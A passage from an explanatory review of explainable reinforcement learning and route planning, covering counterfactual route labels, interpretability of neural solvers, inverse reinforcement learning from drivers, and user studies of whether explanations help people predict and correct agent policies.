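Suppose the van leaves B at 9:00. Customer C is 20 minutes away and closes at 9:25. Customer D is 5 minutes away, is open all day, and is 25 minutes from C. If the van goes to D first, it reaches C at 9:30, after C has closed. So it goes to C first, although D is nearer, because it can arrive at 9:20 and still serve both customers.

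The software also labels each leg by its apparent purpose, such as saving distance or meeting a time limit. To create training labels, the researchers solved the rest of each trip again without the time limits. If the next stop stayed the same, they labeled the leg as saving distance, and otherwise as meeting a time limit. In this example, the van would go to D first if C never closed, so the leg to C is labeled as meeting a time limit. A trained classifier predicts these labels for 10,000 routes in about three seconds or less. It scored 84 to 95 out of 100 on three types of problem, but only 67 to 79 on a fourth type with three possible labels.

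Finally, GPT-4 turns the comparison into text. The researchers' example is a day trip in Kyoto, where going to Kiyomizu-dera temple next would have meant missing a later stop. They evaluated the text themselves and only for that trip.

The method works with any solver, because it examines only the route. For the same reason, its labels describe what a leg achieves, which may not be why the solver chose it. If a network always visited outlying customers first, its legs would be labeled "time limit" whenever that habit happened to meet a time limit. The comparison is still useful, because if the alternative route is shorter and misses no customers, the user has found a mistake in the original.

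Another approach is to examine how the solution depends on its input data. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) fits simple approximations to the total cost and to the individual routing decisions, favoring approximations that agree with each other. On a problem with 16 customers and 4 vehicles, these explanations were more consistent with each other than ordinary linear approximations and nearly as accurate.

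Researchers have to examine a learned solver's internal activations to find out what it responds to. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*) trained a network on random maps with 100 stops, and its routes came within about 1% of the best possible. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to the network's activations. Some of the autoencoder's features were active for stops on the outer edge of the map, some for stops in dense clusters, and others for stops on one side of a dividing line.

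An "edge" feature would make sense, because the shortest round trip on a flat map always visits the outermost stops in their order around the edge. But Narad and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They found the features by colouring the stops on ten maps at a time and looking for patterns, and they chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how easy the features were to interpret. They didn't change a feature to see whether the network picked a different stop. Without that test, a dispatcher can't conclude that the van went to an outlying village because of the "edge" feature. The stops on the training maps were also spread evenly over a square, as few delivery rounds are.

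### Drivers who take another way

Unlike a robot, a human driver may not follow the planned route. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* measures how often people's trips exactly match the route Google Maps suggests. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from routes people have driven and looks for a reward that would make those routes the best choice. With this method, the share of exact matches rose by 16% to 24% in relative terms, so if 50 trips in 100 had matched before, 58 to 62 would match afterwards.

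The improvement shows that people depart from suggested routes in partly predictable ways. The match rate can't show why they do so. One driver may avoid a difficult turn, another may know where to park, and a third may have missed an exit. The rate also covers Google Maps users in general rather than delivery drivers.

What an explanation could achieve depends on why the driver left the route. Alsheeb and Brandão cite user research in which "why was my route chosen?" was a common difficulty, and which recommended telling people about congestion and closures. A driver who doesn't know that Endell Street is closed may stay on the route after hearing about it. But if a driver leaves because roadworks have blocked a customer's loading bay, they have information that the planner lacks and are probably right to leave. The explanation is then more useful to the dispatcher, who can see that the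 route calculation didn't include loading bays. A delivery firm that logs only the departures can't distinguish these cases without asking the drivers.

Training on drivers' choices may make surprising routes less common without making the remaining ones easier to explain. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Optimization* (2023), the research paper behind the Google Maps work, describes models with up to 360 million adjustable numbers. A route planner that uses a reward learned this way may choose a left turn because drivers usually turn left there, and the model may contain no record of what those drivers were avoiding.

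## Do explanations help people predict and correct a policy?

An explanation should help a supervisor predict what the robot will do, or work out what to repair when it does the wrong thing. Researchers usually don't check whether it does. Only 55 of the 238 papers in Saulières's core set included a user study, and the same number compared their explanations with those of another method.

### What researchers can measure

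A robot's screen might read "Avoiding congestion in aisle A" while the robot follows yellow tape into aisle B. An engineer could test that message in four ways.

| Measure | Test | Result for the false message |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: does the explanation match what drives the policy? | Change the recorded share of queues and watch the robot. | It fails, because the robot still enters B. |
| Stability: do similar situations get similar explanations? | Move the robot a few centimetres and generate the message again. | It passes, because the message stays the same. |
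| Opinion: do people find it clear and helpful? | Ask supervisors to rate it. | It probably passes. |
| Success at a task: can people do something better with it? | Ask supervisors which aisle the robot will take. | It passes until someone moves the tape. |

A fidelity test can reveal that the message is false, but it can't show whether people would understand a true one. A prediction test can also reveal the false message, but only if it includes situations in which the queues and the tape point to different aisles. Supervisors who saw only ordinary trips, where the two agree, would predict the robot's turns correctly for the wrong reason.

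### The case for tests without people

*XRL-Bench* (2024), by Xiong, Hu and colleagues at the games company NetEase, argues for tests that need no human judges. User studies are slow and expensive, and testers with different skills may reach different conclusions. People also tend to prefer simple explanations, so researchers who rely on their judgement may select explanations for their persuasiveness.

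Their software compares methods that score how much each input mattered to an action. Two of its fidelity tests resemble the hiding test for saliency maps, but replace inputs with zeros. Zeroing the highest-ranked inputs should often change the action, and zeroing the lowest-ranked ones should rarely do so. Two other tests add a little random noise to the inputs and measure how far the policy's output shifts.

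The stability measure is the largest value, over all nearby inputs, of

(relative change in the explanation) / (relative change in the input)

If a distance reading changes by 1% and its importance score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the explanation has changed by 50%, so the ratio of the explanation's change to the reading's change is 50. A lower ratio is better, but a method that gave every situation the same scores would get a perfect 0. A good explanation may also have to change abruptly near the point where a policy switches from one aisle to the other.

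The choice of fidelity test can reverse the ranking of two explanation methods. In a spacecraft-landing game, TabularSHAP, developed by Xiong and colleagues, came first of seven methods in both blanking tests but fifth in both noise tests. TabularLIME, an older method, came fifth in both blanking tests and first in both noise tests. The researchers attribute TabularSHAP's weaker results to the noise tests, which they consider imprecise and weakly grounded in theory. But blanking has a similar problem. In cart-pole, readings of zero describe a centred cart with a motionless, upright pole, so replacing a reading with zero gives the policy false information instead of removing information.

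### The case for measuring what people do

Even a perfect fidelity score does not show that a supervisor could use the explanation. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure how an explanation changes what people do. Ratings of clarity or helpfulness measure opinions, which may depend on who answers and how the question is worded. Researchers still often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it on the task it was meant for.

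Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by giving people tasks with right answers. Predictions of the agent's next action are the easiest to check, but one action reveals little about a strategy that takes hundreds of steps. Asking people to identify the agent's overall goal covers the whole strategy, but researchers then have to train several agents with different rewards. Goals for the next few steps would often be more useful to an engineer, but researchers have no agreed way to determine them. People can also try to change a situation so that the agent acts differently, which is close to what a warehouse supervisor does. When people and robots work together, researchers can record the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way.

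Each task is unsuitable for testing some explanations. If a message names the robot's next turn, for example, researchers can't test it by asking people to predict that turn. Gyevnar and Towers would also keep collecting people's ratings, because comparing them with people's results can show whether an explanation makes people confident but wrong. They recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action.

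### Four goals for one game

The Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues used the goal task to compare four kinds of explanation. The researchers trained four agents to play the game, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The first agent received a reward of 1 for each dot it ate. The second received 1 for each energy pill and each ghost it ate (eating a pill lets the player eat ghosts for a short time). The third received 0.5 for every step it stayed alive, and the fourth lost 0.5 for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly.

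The participants were 100 people recruited online. For each question, a participant saw one moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour at that moment, then chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right out of 4 | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
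| Video of a similar training episode | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Summary of forecast rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

Guessing would get 25% of answers right, and about 5 people in 100 would get at least three right by luck. Only the videos led to clearly better results than guessing for all four goals.

Even the videos worked much better for some goals than for others. People recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the dot-eating agent only 40.5%. They mistook the dot-eater for the hunter about as often as they identified it correctly, probably because an agent that chases pills also eats the dots on its way.

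The reward forecasts helped people identify only one of the four goals. People identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, but their accuracy for the other three was close to chance. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign alone. To tell the others apart, they had to work out how often each agent would earn a reward and how large it would be.

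When given descriptions of an agent's next action, people identified the agent that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time. Much of this may come from a habit of guessing "survive", which they chose in 144 of their 400 answers. At that rate, they would have been right about 36% of the time for that agent even if the descriptions had told them nothing. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die.

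The saliency maps seem to have misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to die, for example, 37 answers were "eating dots", and no other goal got more than 25. People evidently assumed that the agent was pursuing whatever the map highlighted, but a network's output may be just as sensitive to a dot the agent isn't trying to eat.

### Confident and wrong

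Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and only 23.9% of those were right. With descriptions of the next action, they were right 20.8% of the time when very confident, less often than when unconfident. Confidence was informative only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31.2% when participants were unconfident to 60.3% when they were very confident.

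People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with how many questions they answered correctly, and neither did their ratings of how easy the task was. They rated the descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although those led to the second-highest accuracy. A warehouse that chose explanations by asking supervisors which ones made sense could therefore pick one they learn nothing from.

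These results come from one game and from paid online participants, who were not engineers and spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey. Some reported that the explanations or the task confused them. The researchers did not check whether people were still paying attention later in the survey. They also asked only four questions per explanation, which is a small number for judging anyone. The agents sometimes played badly, which may have made their goals harder to recognize.

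Showing people only single moments is a more serious limitation for the saliency maps and the descriptions, because both methods explain one action and the task was about a long-term goal. An engineer would normally look at maps from many moments. The earlier chess study, in which maps helped players find the best move, used a task much better suited to a single position.

The videos may have helped simply because people saw the agent play, and a supervisor can already watch the robot. The study had no group that watched randomly chosen clips, so it can't show whether finding a *similar* episode made any difference.

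### Describing an agent and predicting it

An earlier laboratory study found that an explanation can help people describe how an agent makes decisions without helping them predict what it will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people at a US university who had no training in AI. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple war game. At each decision, they predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

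People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent's predictions, which included large penalties for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. The agent had sometimes attacked allies at random during training, and its predictions still reflected those attacks. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

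The predictions didn't improve over the 14 decisions in any group. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to help. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and predicted incorrectly. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

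Combining results from different situations can hide both the benefit and the harm of explanations. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a test in which people predicted a Pac-Man agent's next move. They were right 58.0% of the time with saliency maps of the objects on the screen and 56.5% of the time with plain screenshots, the control. The overall difference was not significant, but people did significantly better with the maps in two of the test situations and significantly better with the screenshots in another.

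People may need to practise with a policy as well as read about it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, treats explanation as teaching. Participants learn to predict the route of a simulated delivery robot that avoids mud and gains a reward at recharging stations. Coloured shapes replace the mud and the stations so that participants can't rely on common sense. In the usual version of this training, participants watch the robot's best routes, predict its route on a new map and see the correct answer if they are wrong. Narayan also gave some participants incorrect routes to correct, and had people explain their reasoning.

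Correcting a route that the robot would never take appears to have helped people remember its policy over time. The best predictions came from people who used the routes to work out what the robot gains and loses. A warehouse could run the same exercise with its supervisors.

### A kitchen with something missing

Explanations made a large difference in a study of fault-finding. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a kitchen that never changed. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked one object, and the robots failed.

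All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the robot to do the right thing. The researchers made these pictures by training a network to predict the situation before an action from the action and its result. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

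| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People with the pictures took about as long as the others, and found the task less demanding. They also trusted the system more.

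The last of the four changes most resembles the yellow tape example. The robot could have made the coffee without the missing object but had learned to depend on it, as the warehouse robot depends on the tape. Only one of the 33 people who saw no pictures identified this cause, perhaps because people look for causes that would matter to a sensible cook. Of the 37 who saw the pictures, 10 identified it.

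The task probably explains much of the difference from the Ms. Pac-Man study. People with a picture of the expected kitchen could compare it with the real one and spot the missing object, whereas people with a saliency map had to infer a long-term goal from a few bright patches. Each kitchen also had only one fault. The researchers had deliberately trained the robots to cope with only one layout, and one of the four snapshots always showed the moment the robot first went wrong. In practice, a supervisor would first have to find that moment in hours of recordings.

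Gyevnar and Towers warn that an explanation of this kind often contains the answer to the test. That makes it a poor test of how well people understand the policy, but the explanation would still be useful to a supervisor who wants to know what is wrong, provided the pictures are accurate. Singh and colleagues tested whether people could find the change, but they did not test whether the robot would have acted correctly in the pictured kitchen. An engineer could check that without participants by rebuilding the kitchen in the simulator and running the robot in it.

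### From finding a fault to correcting it

Few studies follow people from identifying a fault through to repairing it. Xiong and colleagues describe one such repair at NetEase. Bots in a fighting game were supposed to follow a left attack with a special move, but they made a second left attack first. The engineers calculated which inputs had kept a bot from choosing the special move. The main one was a flag that marked the move as unavailable. They traced this to a programming error that stopped the game from registering the bot as standing on the ground after an attack. After they fixed the error, the bots learned the correct sequence.

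The successful repair is good evidence that the explanation identified a real cause. It is weaker evidence that the method saves time, because the developers chose the example themselves and no other engineers tried to find the error without the scores.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested correction in a controlled experiment with a physical robot arm. People taught the arm to carry a mug by guiding it by hand, and the software inferred a reward from their movements. If the movements pass a laptop at many different distances, the software can't determine whether the distance is unimportant or the teachers were concentrating on something else. The researchers' method treats such variation as a sign that a feature needs clarifying and requests more demonstrations.

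Twelve people gave additional demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the arm carry out its current plan, and after a message that named the uncertain feature, such as the distance to the laptop. The researchers scored each learned reward by the quality of the movements it selected, on a scale normalised by the range of possible scores. The score rose by 0.021 after the message, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the arm.

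The difference was statistically significant, but it came largely from how the software used the demonstrations. After the message, the software gave the named feature more weight, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. Without this adjustment, the score fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The message may have helped mainly by giving the software information about what its teachers were paying attention to.

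The message did change what people did. Most reported emphasising the feature it named, while those who had only watched the arm often misidentified the problem. But the message didn't make the work feel significantly easier. Five of the twelve people liked it best, five preferred to watch the arm, and two wanted no guidance. One person who preferred watching found it easier to make a small change to a movement they had just seen.

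The researchers made sure the message always named the right feature. In normal use, the software would have to infer the feature and could get it wrong. People would then focus on the coffee, for example, when the problem was the laptop. The software would give little weight to how they moved around the laptop, so even a demonstration that kept well clear of it might not correct the robot.
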